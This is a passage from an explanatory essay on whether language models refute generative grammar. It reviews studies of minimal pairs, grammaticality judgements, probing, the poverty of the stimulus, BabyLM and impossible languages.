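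Katzir (2023) gives different reasons in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*. People often stumble over nested clauses but do better with more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they know more than they can use at once. Katzir argued that language models have no such division between competence and performance, and don't separate what is ungrammatical from what is merely unlikely. His point about time was reasonable for the models of 2023. Newer models are trained to reason at length before answering and often do better with more steps, so they now have at least a rough counterpart to the human gain from extra time. Katzir also says that the models don't explain why unrelated languages share certain patterns, and more computing time doesn't answer that objection.

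### Hinton and the five-wheeled car

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods for training neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is even less patient with Chomsky than Piantadosi is. He told Yascha Mounk that language models start with no innate knowledge of language and do what Chomsky would have called impossible. At a panel on intelligence research on 20 November 2023, transcribed in the blog post *Hinton on Chomsky* (2024), he compared Chomsky to someone who wants to understand cars but, instead of asking how the engine works, asks why there are cars with three wheels and four wheels but never five. Hinton thinks meaning is what makes language work, and that Chomsky studied which sentence structures are impossible in order to avoid studying meaning.

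The comparison is partly fair, because Chomsky's work has concentrated on structure. But why no car has five wheels is a reasonable question, and knowing everything about engines wouldn't answer it. Hinton has shown at most that Chomsky chose a less important question. Hinton also says that the networks needed no innate structure, only random weights and a lot of data. This overlooks the design of the network, which the experiment with hierarchical rules suggests affects what it learns.

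Hinton's more important claim is that predicting the next word really well requires understanding. He made it on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2023, in reply to people who call the models autocomplete. He argued that a system can't reliably predict the answer to a question unless it has in some way understood the question. This is convincing for new and difficult text, such as the last line of a new proof, where word frequencies are unlikely to be enough. A model can complete "The capital of France is" from a memorised phrase. The argument is weaker as a general principle. Prediction improves by small steps, and many of the early ones come from shallow regularities, so a low average error doesn't show which words the model predicted by understanding. The argument also treats understanding as an ability, and someone who thinks it requires experience or a link to the world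 will not accept good prediction as proof.

### Putting the structure back in

Piantadosi and his critics mostly assume that a successful network counts against generative grammar. In *Not-So-Strange Love*, R. Thomas McCoy and his colleagues challenge that assumption with experiments. They used a generative theory of which syllables a language can have to produce many artificial languages. They then trained a network on one language after another, much as Lake and Baroni did with changing word meanings, until it had learned what the languages had in common. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any in its training.

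The network's version of the theory differs slightly from the original. In the original, certain languages are impossible, but the network could learn even those if it got far more data. McCoy suggests two ways to view this. One is that the network combines a generative preference for structure with the gradual learning that connectionists expect. The other is that the strict theory describes the system at an abstract level and the weights describe how it works in detail, which comes close to Pinker and Prince's implementational connectionism.

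McCoy also suggests that ordinary language models may already get some structure of this kind from their design or from training on highly structured text such as computer code. If so, Hinton and Piantadosi could be right that nobody wrote a grammar into the models, but part of the models' success could still come from the kind of structure that generative linguists describe.

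## Have language models learned grammar, or only which strings are common?

If ordinary language models contain some of the structure that generative linguists describe, a sentence's grammaticality should affect the probability they assign to it. That probability also depends on the sentence's words and message, so linguists test for the effect of grammar by comparing grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that are otherwise nearly identical.

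### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and the other not:

> The keys to the cabinet in the hallway are missing.
>
> The keys to the cabinet in the hallway is missing.

The researcher gives both sentences to a model and checks which has the lower total surprisal. The words before the verb are identical, so they add the same amount to both totals. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.24 and "is" 0.06. Their surprisals are −ln 0.24 ≈ 1.4 and −ln 0.06 ≈ 2.8, so the model gets this pair right despite the two singular nouns between "keys" and the verb.

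The model might also have got the pair right because it gives "are" a higher probability in general. Researchers therefore swap singular and plural and test "The key to the cabinets in the hallways is missing" against the version with "are". If "is" now gets a probability of 0.15 and "are" gets 0.20, the surprisals are 1.9 and 1.6, and the model fails because the wrong verb has the lower surprisal. Researchers can conclude that a model has learned agreement only if it gets both versions right over many sentences.

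Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why the method works. On their account, the probability of a string depends on how likely people are to express its message and on whether they make a mistake in doing so. Let $P(m)$ be the probability of the message, $\epsilon$ the chance of an error and $K$ the number of different errors a speaker could make. In simplified form, the two members of a pair then have the probabilities

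$$P(\text{good}) \approx P(m)(1-\epsilon), \qquad P(\text{bad}) \approx P(m)(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

The message cancels out of the comparison, which leaves a ratio of $K/\epsilon$. If speakers make an error once in a hundred sentences ($\epsilon = 0.01$) and have 20 errors to choose from ($K = 20$), the good sentence is 2,000 times as probable as the bad one. But a bad sentence will still be more probable than a good one if its message is more than 2,000 times as common. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom talk about several moons.

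Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they had predicted, differences in probability within a pair correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the two sentences, while the probabilities of unpaired good and bad sentences overlapped heavily.

### Agreement, gaps and rare constructions

Newer results have superseded the early ones on agreement. In figures that Futrell and Mahowald reproduce, GPT-2, a 2019 model, assigned the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one for every plural subject and for 79 per cent of singular ones. People score 85 per cent on the same task.

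Good scores can also come from shallow cues. Futrell and Mahowald point out that a model based on counts of short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs covering 67 types of sentence. Controlling a model's training text gives better evidence. In a 2025 experiment that they describe, Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which every subject was right next to its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". It was therefore consistent with either of two rules, that a verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the nearest noun. The trained networks gave "The key to the cabinets is" a higher probability than "The key to the cabinets are". If they had learned only which strings were common, they should have given "cabinets are" the higher probability.

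Networks do not always generalise this way. In 2018, recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the hierarchical rule.

Filler-gap dependencies are harder than agreement. In "What did the chef cook?", "what" fills a gap after "cook", where the object would normally stand. English also allows a second gap that depends on the first, called a parasitic gap, as in "Which report did you file without reading?" When a question joins two clauses, as in "What did Anna buy and Tom sell?", both clauses need a gap, so "What did Anna buy and Tom sell the car?" is ungrammatical.

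*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports how GPT-4, a 2023 model, rated 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences. The model was 100 per cent accurate on English parasitic gaps. On questions with joined clauses, it was 83 per cent accurate in English but only 29 per cent accurate in Norwegian. Parasitic gaps are rare in ordinary speech and writing, so counting common strings probably does not explain the perfect score. But linguists have written a lot about them in English, and the training text probably included some of that writing. The low Norwegian score shows that GPT-4 had not learned the joined-clause pattern equally well in both languages.

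Models trained on little text do much worse. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes a model with the same design as Meta's OPT, trained on 100 million words. In nearly a third of the BLiMP types, it consistently gave the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. These included violations of island constraints, which rule out questions such as "What did you make the claim that Kyle bought?" The errors usually appeared early in training and persisted. Next-word prediction can therefore lead to good grammar but doesn't guarantee it.

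### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would be the one talking. Without "Bill", the sentence means that other people can't talk to John. In their 2023 essay, Chomsky and his co-authors suggested that a learning program might misinterpret the shorter sentence. It could follow the pattern of "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where the missing object is understood as "something or other", and interpret the sentence to mean that John won't talk to someone or other.

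They presented this as something a program might do and did not report testing one. The analogy they suggested is also a poor guess about how a program that learns from text would read the sentence. "John ate" is an ordinary sentence and "John talked to" is not, so text contains plenty of evidence that "to" needs an object somewhere. In "John is too stubborn to talk to," that object has to be John. GPT-4's ratings of sentences with parasitic gaps are also indirect evidence against the misreading, because those sentences too leave out an object that an earlier phrase must supply, though rating a sentence is not the same as working out who does what in it.

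Asking a chatbot to paraphrase the sentence would now prove little, since linguists have discussed it for decades and the essay made it famous. A better test would use new sentences, such as "The mayor is too vain to argue with", and compare the surprisal of two continuations, "so people avoid her" and "so she avoids people". If a model parses the sentence correctly, the first continuation should have lower surprisal. Removing "with" should lower the surprisal of the second relative to the first.

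### Asking for a judgement

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical, and the researchers put each one to the models ten times. They ran the tests between November 2022 and February 2023, so the results describe older models.

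The models were right 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They answered "yes" to 75 per cent of the questions, and the newer GPT-3 answered "yes" to 89 per cent. None of them did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and they often changed their answers when asked the same question again. Eighty native speakers did no better than the models on grammatical sentences but were much more accurate and consistent on ungrammatical ones.

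Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, returned to the same sentences. They wrote a partner for each one that differed only in the feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences instead of asking the models to judge them. The models scored at or near 100 per cent on seven of the eight sentence types. The exception was centre embedding, in which clauses sit inside other clauses, and people judged only 47 per cent of those sentences correctly. The lower a sentence's surprisal (how improbable it was under the model) compared with its partner's, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two versions of GPT-3.

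Hu and colleagues then asked the direct question again, in the exact wording the human participants had seen. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than the participants, and the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except the older GPT-3. The clearest evidence that the way of asking matters is that both versions of GPT-3 stayed close to chance on this question, though they distinguished good sentences from bad ones very well when Hu and colleagues compared probabilities.

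The answer to a direct question also depends on how the model interprets "grammatically correct" and whether it responds in the right format. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) identifies another source of error. Models asked for a judgement often paraphrase the sentence first, and the paraphrase may fix what made it ungrammatical.

Some of the models' supposed errors also reflect disagreement among English speakers about what is grammatical. Dentella and colleagues counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 per cent of their participants accepted it.

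The results for GPT-3 fit Lupyan's observation that base models have grammatical knowledge they cannot use to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In his preliminary tests, base models could produce an implausible sentence such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to produce an ungrammatical one. He notes that young children also use language long before they can make such judgements. The ability to judge may still help a system use language, a possibility Lupyan raises because fine-tuning improves both judgement and conversation.

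### Glarts

In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave 26 much harder prompts to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that works through a problem before answering. One set of prompts starts from "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" is also a verb meaning "follow". It means that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs.

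Murphy and colleagues then told the model to pretend that "glart" was both a name for some aliens and a word for the act of pleasing. They asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. On the intended reading it isn't, because the last word has no role in the sentence. The model judged it grammatical, and judged a version with two more "glarts" grammatical too.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that even as professional linguists they weren't sure how to answer. It is unclear from the prompt whether the new verb takes an object, or whether its subject is the creature that pleases or the one that is pleased. They got the intended answer from Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, which added that the analysis would change if the verb worked like Spanish "gustar". However, they print the string with one word missing, so they may have run a slightly different test.

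In another prompt, Murphy and colleagues asked for a tree diagram, in line with minimalist syntax, of "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". The sentence is missing a verb, and the model failed to detect this. Lupyan calls it absurd to conclude from such a failure that the model lacks basic linguistic structure, because his five-year-old is a highly competent language user who can't draw a parse tree either. He is right that explicit analysis is a poor test of whether someone knows a language. But drawing trees is a fair test of a published claim that Murphy and colleagues also wanted to check, that language models are "better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics".

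Their results are hard to interpret without human scores. They acknowledge that they have none, that their samples were small, and that the bad trees may reflect trouble with drawing. When one prompt asked the model to assess 16 sentences, it correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones, which is the opposite of the bias that Dentella and colleagues had found. One of the three, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", is grammatical if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a robot, but many English speakers would probably reject it too.

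When Murphy and colleagues asked for an unmistakably ungrammatical sentence, the model produced a surreal but grammatical one. This failure is harder to excuse, because a person could have typed a random list of words. The model seems to have confused strange meaning with bad grammar, much like Lupyan's base models.

Lupyan informally tested a related skill in GPT-5, writing sentences that are grammatical but as meaningless as possible. Participants found its sentences about as meaningless as those people wrote, and they identified the source of both kinds with similar success. GPT-5 wrote "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", and a person wrote "Burpy trees monkey in mountain poodle".

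### Inside the network

People can judge a sentence on its own, but minimal pairs don't test this ability. Leivada and others, quoted in Hu and colleagues' 2025 paper, argue that if a model needs a comparison to tell good sentences from bad, it already differs from people. They say that if probability reveals grammaticality, some cut-off in probability should separate the good sentences from the bad. Hu and colleagues reply that we shouldn't expect such a cut-off, because a sentence's probability also depends on its message. This is a good defence of minimal pairs, but it also means that the probability of a single sentence is not a judgement of its grammar. If a model has anything like such a judgement, researchers must look for it in the network's internal activity.

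One way to look is with a probe, a simple program that tries to read a property from that activity. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books and made a damaged copy of each. They inserted random words, deleted words or shuffled five neighbouring ones. They then ran the sentences through base models with 1 to 9 billion weights and trained a probe to separate the originals from the copies. The probe computes

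$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activity values at the end of the sentence and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The result, $p$, is the estimated probability that the sentence is grammatical. Because the probe only adds up weighted values, it can't work out much grammar itself. The information has to be present in $h$ already, in a fairly simple form.

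Wang and colleagues tested the probes on English sentences that people had selected or labelled for grammaticality, whose errors were subtler than random damage. The probes separated good sentences from bad ones better than string probability did. String probability did better on pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but one was less plausible. One would expect this pattern if the networks represent grammaticality partly separately from likelihood. These results are good evidence against Katzir's strong claim that this distinction is "entirely foreign" to language models.

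The probes also worked to some extent in languages they had not been trained on. The table gives the results for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Language | String probability | Probe trained on English |
|---|---|---|
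| Swedish | 66% | 83% |
| Dutch | 63% | 73% |
| Italian | 56% | 70% |
| Russian | 47% | 65% |
| Japanese | 59% | 70% |
| Chinese | 58% | 67% |

A probe that had learned only which English strings are common would be little use in Japanese, so the network must represent some grammatical information similarly across languages. But the probe still made many errors, and probes trained on other languages transferred less well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker transfer may be due to the dominance of English in the training text. The shared representation may therefore be centred on English rather than neutral between languages.

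A probe also can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, but causal interventions can test this. A researcher can run "The keys to the cabinet" through a network and replace part of its internal activity with the corresponding activity from "The key to the cabinet". If "is" then becomes more probable than "are", that activity helps to determine the verb. If the same replacement for "cabinet" makes no difference, the network relies on the head of the phrase rather than the nearest noun. Futrell and Mahowald regard such studies, together with probing, as the most important evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure. They also cite work in which the representations generalise across languages.

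The circuits that Hanna and colleagues isolated are also causal evidence, but the circuits for different formal tasks overlap little, which suggests a collection of mechanisms more than a single grammar. Futrell and Mahowald accept that a model's hidden analysis of a sentence can be wrong and that its representations don't always generalise as people's do. They claim only that models represent the kinds of structure that linguists have proposed.

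Murphy and colleagues object more specifically that language models capture "horizontal" relations between words but are much weaker on "vertical" structure, the way words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Evidence from agreement alone can't settle this, because a network could link "keys" to "are" without representing "the keys to the cabinet" as a unit. To answer the objection, researchers would have to intervene on whole phrases and show that the network treats a phrase of any length as it treats a single noun.

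The critics have not kept to one position on how much grammar the models have. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues, including Leivada, concluded that the models "have not yet grasped formal language competence". *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), which Leivada co-wrote, still lists grammaticality judgements among the models' weaknesses. But it suggests that one way to frame the models' mixed record is that they have acquired formal but not functional competence, which is close to what Mahowald and colleagues argued in 2023.

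## Does it matter that language models learn differently from children?

Two learners can arrive at the same grammar after very different experience. The experience matters to Chomsky's followers because their main argument for universal grammar is that children know more about their language than the speech they hear could teach them without inborn help. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

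### Moving the right auxiliary

The standard example is the way English speakers turn statements into questions. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, illustrate it with a walrus:

> My walrus can giggle.
>
> Can my walrus giggle?

A child who hears many such pairs could draw either of two conclusions. Under the linear rule, the first auxiliary in the sentence (a word like "can" or "will") moves to the front. Under the hierarchical rule, the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb moves. Both rules work for "My walrus can giggle" because it has only one auxiliary. They give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle", where the subject contains a clause of its own:

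> Hierarchical rule: Can my walrus that will eat giggle?
>
> Linear rule: Will my walrus that eat can giggle?

Chomsky argued in 1971 that questions like these are so infrequent that a child may never hear one. Yet everyone who learns English ends up with the hierarchical rule. He concluded that children never consider the linear rule, because an inborn constraint limits them to rules based on structure.

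Some critics doubt that the decisive questions are so rare. Others accept that they are, but think a weaker preference could also lead a child to the right rule. Kodner and colleagues pointed out that any learner needs preferences of some kind. Someone who hears a blue triangle called a "blick" could take the word to mean "triangle" or "blue thing", and whatever leads them to choose one meaning over the other is an inductive bias. The dispute is over whether the bias that leads children to the right rule for English questions has to be a constraint on grammar. Neural networks can help test this because experimenters control all the text they are trained on.

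McCoy and colleagues generated 120,000 sentences from a small artificial English with 66 words. They trained networks to either repeat a statement or turn it into a question. Statements like "My walrus that will eat can giggle" appeared only in the repeating task, so the training never showed which auxiliary to move. They tried three recurrent designs, each with and without attention, and trained 100 copies of each from different random starting weights.

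Only one of the six designs, a "gated" network with attention, strongly preferred the main verb's auxiliary. Without attention, the same network moved the first auxiliary nearly every time, as did most copies of another popular design, the LSTM, with or without attention. The simplest networks showed little preference. Futrell and Mahowald's statement that these recurrent networks ended up with a linear rule describes most of the designs but leaves out the gated network with attention. Even one success counts against the strict claim that no learner could reach the hierarchical rule from such data without an inborn constraint.

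The success was limited, though. McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, and the gated network with attention produced the complete correct question about 3 per cent of the time. In 21 per cent of its outputs it made a mistake that children also make, leaving a copy of the fronted auxiliary in its original place, as in "Can my walrus that will eat can giggle?" In another 24 per cent it put one auxiliary at the front and deleted the other, as in "Can my walrus that eat can giggle?" The standard study of children's questions, from 1987, found no errors of this kind.

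In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), the same researchers added a second task and found that the gated network's preference was not general. The networks had to change past-tense sentences to the present, and could make the verb agree with its subject (the hierarchical rule) or with the nearest noun. Only networks that received each sentence's correct phrase structure as part of their input followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) found that transformers generalize by word order rather than hierarchical structure.

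### Predicting the statement as well

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, suspected that the earlier networks had failed because of what they were learning to do. Those networks read the statement but learned only from their errors on the question. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the statement, the question and a marker between them make up 21 items, of which the question is the last ten. A language model learns from its errors on all 21:

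$$L_{\text{question}} = -\sum_{t=12}^{21} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}), \qquad L_{\text{all}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{21} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on the 2020 question data and on four similar tasks, using five training objectives. Only language modelling gave good results on all five tasks. On the decisive English questions, the networks picked the right auxiliary about 75 per cent of the time on average, and some copies did so every time. A recurrent network also switched to the hierarchical rule when it was trained to predict every word.

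Their explanation is that the hierarchical rule is simpler when the grammar must cover statements too. A network that predicts only the question needs just the rule "move the first auxiliary". To predict whole sentences, it must also handle agreement and clauses inside clauses, and one set of phrase-structure rules covers all of these. Ahuja and colleagues tested this by writing hierarchical and linear grammars for a simplified agreement task and scoring each for simplicity and fit to the data. The transformers generalised hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, but not in a case where the linear grammar did.

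The linear rule had not gone away, however. Ahuja and colleagues took a half-trained network that got 30 per cent of the decisive questions right and switched off different sets of its attention components. With one set off, the network got every question right, and with another off, it got every one wrong, as the linear rule would. They could still find both parts of the network late in training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, no linear part formed. A network that answers correctly may therefore contain the wrong rule as well as the right one, if its training text fits both.

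These experiments show that a preference for hierarchy can come from predicting whole sentences, without any built-in constraint on grammar. However, they used small, regular languages, and real speech to children is much messier. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore and colleagues gave the question test to networks trained on 9.6 million words of such speech. Those networks failed to follow the hierarchical rule, according to a review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026).

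### How much a child hears

English-speaking children aged two to three have heard about 10 to 20 million words, according to *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026). Only 5 to 10 million of these may be much use for learning grammar, because babies spend most of their first year learning the sounds. By age five, when several studies find that children process syntax much as adults do, they have heard about 50 million words. At 10 million words a year, a child would need roughly 200,000 years to hear as many words as there are tokens in Llama 2's training text.

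The BabyLM competition tests how well networks can learn language without this advantage. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited repetition, because they consider dozens or hundreds of passes over the same text implausible for a child. A model in the 10-million-word category may now process at most 100 million words, or ten passes over its text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that the most popular approach was to order the training material, for example from easy to hard. The best entries instead changed the network's design or its training objective.

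On the minimal pairs in BLiMP, the best model in Bazin and colleagues' review, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 per cent. But GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, which a listener can't do. Of the models trained on 100 million words that only predict the next word, the best scored 75 per cent.

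*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new multilingual category for the 2026 competition. On an interim leaderboard from 6 May, quoted in *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the top scores on minimal pairs in each language were 80.75 per cent for English, 81.70 per cent for Dutch and 78.60 per cent for Chinese. Networks can evidently learn a good deal of grammar from a human-sized amount of text, in Dutch and Chinese as well as English.

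BLiMP, though, mostly covers common patterns rather than the rare ones that the poverty of the stimulus argument concerns. On a newer set of minimal pairs built around the examples that Chomskyans use, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On question formation it was hardly better than chance, and increasing the training text to 50 million words did not help.

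Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from training on the kind of language children hear. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that the networks learn differently from children, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to what children hear. This is suggestive, but researchers disagree about how much speech addressed to children matters even for children's own learning. In some societies, such as the Tsimane of Bolivia, adults speak to young children very little.

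The review's main conclusion is that neural networks have not refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument, contrary to what Piantadosi and others believe. Models have reached human-like scores only after training on far more text than people encounter. When trained on human amounts, they fall short on the crucial cases. Bazin and colleagues add that this doesn't prove the argument right either. The failures show only what a few dozen designs have managed since 2023, and Ahuja and colleagues' result shows that one change in training can reverse the outcome.

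### Two-year-olds and "the"

Minimal pairs are also a strange way to compare models with children, because two-year-olds can't reliably judge sentences. Vázquez Martínez and Yang instead used a choice children make all the time, between "a" and "the". They used recordings of 12 English-speaking children, aged two to three, talking with their mothers. Wherever a child had said "a" or "the" before a noun, they gave a model the conversation so far and the child's sentence, and recorded the probability of each article.

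Their first measure concerns form. A child who has a general rule should be willing to put either word before any singular noun, while a child who has only memorised phrases might always say "the bathroom" and "a bath". In the recordings, only about 25 per cent of the children's nouns occurred with both words, which some researchers took as evidence of memorising. But most nouns come up only a few times, and most have a favourite. If a speaker with a general rule uses a noun $k$ times and picks its favourite with probability $p$, the chance that both words turn up is

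$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.82$, a typical figure for English, the chance is zero for a noun used once, 30 per cent for one used twice and 63 per cent for one used five times. Across all the nouns, a speaker with a general rule should use 24 per cent with both words, which is close to the children's 25 per cent.

The other measure concerns function. When a mother asks whether her child has ever had an itch, the child may answer, "That's the itch over there." The switch from "an" to "the" is right because the child now has a particular itch in mind. "That's an itch over there" would be grammatical but odd in reply. Adults talking to each other switch in about 21.5 per cent of such cases, and the children did so in 22.6 per cent.

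Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested 45 models, and 30 of them passed the test of form. Some of these had trained on only 10 million words, about as many as the children had heard, but no model with that little training passed the test of function. Typical small models switched in about 43 per cent of cases, as if their choices depended little on what the mother had just said. Only two models passed both tests, one trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion.

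A model passed if its figures did not differ significantly from the human benchmark, so borderline cases deserve little weight. One 100-million-word model failed the function test with a switching rate of 24.7 per cent, while a model trained on far more text passed with 23.9. The gap between 43 per cent and the children's 22.6 is too large to dismiss as borderline. Many of the models had probably seen these recordings in training, which makes the failures more telling. The study included no model with more than a billion weights, so we can't infer from it how today's chatbots would do. It does show that small models can learn that "a" and "the" both go with nouns long before they learn when to use each, whereas children of two or three can already do both.

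### Impossible languages

A child's inborn limits should also make some languages unlearnable, whereas Chomsky and his co-authors called language models "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" in their 2023 essay. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues point out in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) that Chomsky and those who agree with him had cited only one experiment for this claim. For their own experiment, they rewrote the 100-million-word BabyLM text according to various rules that no human language seems to follow, then trained GPT-2 models from scratch on each version.

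The table shows the main kinds of rule, applied to "He cleans his very messy shelf". The examples use whole words, although most of the rules apply to the word pieces that GPT-2 takes as input.

| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy his shelf He very cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for each sentence length | cleans very He shelf messy his |
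| Local shuffle | The same reordering within every group of three | his He cleans shelf very messy |
| Even-odd | Every other word, then the words left out | He his messy cleans very shelf |
| Reversal | The whole sentence backwards | shelf messy very his cleans He |
| Counting | A marker (S for singular) replaces the verb's ending, four words after the verb | He clean his very messy shelf S |

Each group of languages had a control that was English or very close to it. The control for the counting languages also replaced verb endings with markers, but put them directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy shelf".

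Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average surprisal per word. If the average surprisal is 3, the perplexity is about 20, the same as if the model gave 20 words equal probability each time. They trained five models on each language and tested them at intervals on 10,000 new sentences.

In the shuffle group, English had the lowest perplexity throughout training and random shuffling had the highest. The fixed shuffles were next highest, followed by the local shuffles, which were easier when the shuffled groups were smaller. Reversed text was only a little harder than its control. Kallini and colleagues called the differences among the counting languages "quite minimal", although the control again did best.

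Not all of these differences are evidence about the learner. Nobody could predict a random order, so even a perfect learner would have a high perplexity there. The other languages are more informative because their rules can be undone. If each English sentence $s$ becomes exactly one new sentence $f(s)$, and no two become the same one, then

$$p(f(s)) = p(s)$$

and a perfect learner would find the new language no less predictable than English. When GPT-2 has more trouble with a fixed shuffle or a reversal, the difference must therefore come from GPT-2 and its training, that is, from an inductive bias. Chomsky's claim that language models learn both kinds of language equally well is false for this model.

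The counting languages are the most interesting, because linguists often give counting rules as examples of what human grammar excludes. Kallini and colleagues measured the surprisal of the markers alone in these languages. It was lowest for markers directly after the verb, and it also rose more when such a marker was missing. Still, the models learned to predict the markers four places later. They counted word pieces more easily than words, which no person would.

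Kallini and colleagues then swapped activity from the plural version of a sentence into the networks to see where this changed the marker. In all three languages, information about number stayed at the subject's position in the early layers and then moved to the position just before the marker. The model trained on the control developed this mechanism sooner, but the models trained on counting rules developed it too. So GPT-2 learns the more natural rule more readily, but it can learn the unnatural one in much the same way.

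### Counting and constituents

Tim Hunter, a linguist, objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues do not compare impossible languages with languages based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. In their counting experiment, the control rule, "put the marker directly after the verb", does not use constituents either, so GPT-2 may have learned it more easily just because the marker is close to the verb.

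A fairer comparison would keep the distances similar and vary only whether the rule refers to a phrase. For instance, the marker could come after the verb's whole object in one language and four words after the verb in the other. In "He clean his very messy shelf S", both rules put the marker in the same place. In "They clean windows every Friday morning", the phrase rule puts it after "windows" and the counting rule puts it after "morning". If a model learned the phrase rule more easily even when the marker was, on average, equally far from the verb in both languages, that would be evidence that it prefers structure. Hunter has proposed pairs of languages to address this issue. Until researchers have tested models on such pairs, the 2024 results are good evidence that GPT-2 prefers English to scrambled English, but weak evidence that it prefers phrase rules to counting rules.

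Three studies from 2025 went beyond English or beyond scrambled text. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, write that two of them reached conclusions similar to theirs. Yang and colleagues compared possible and impossible versions of several languages, and Xu and colleagues studied typologically implausible languages, whose features go against patterns common among the world's languages. The third study, by Ziv and colleagues, gave what Kallini and Potts call "a more mixed picture", so it is still unclear how far the preference extends.

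Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell are more sceptical. In 2020 they found that recurrent networks trained on unnatural text, including reversed sentences, could still learn subject-verb agreement very accurately. This was the one experiment that Chomsky and his allies had cited. In a recent commentary, Bowers and Mitchell say that Kallini and colleagues found only two impossible languages harder than English and concluded that networks need no linguistic biases. Futrell and Mahowald, who helped write that 2024 paper, reply that every impossible language was harder and that the paper attributes the difference to biases that suit language. The paper supports Futrell and Mahowald on both points. But Bowers and Mitchell have reason to be unimpressed by some of the differences in difficulty, since a preference that barely affects perplexity is much weaker than a limit on what can be learned.

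The results may also depend on the type of network. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained GPT-2 and LSTM models on normal English, reversed English, and English in which the position of "not" depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. GPT-2 did much worse on reversed sentences, while the LSTMs did about equally well on all three. The LSTM result fits what Bowers and Mitchell had found with recurrent networks. However, Wang and Ma trained only one model for each condition, and on the BabyLM text even GPT-2 handled the odd-even rule almost as well as normal English.

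### When people learn an impossible rule

People can learn such rules, contrary to what the comparison assumes. In *Broca's area and the language instinct* (2003), Musso, Moro and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and some invented rules that placed words by counting. Futrell and Mahowald note that the participants learned the invented rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones. These participants had human language, so learning an impossible rule can't by itself show that a learner lacks it.

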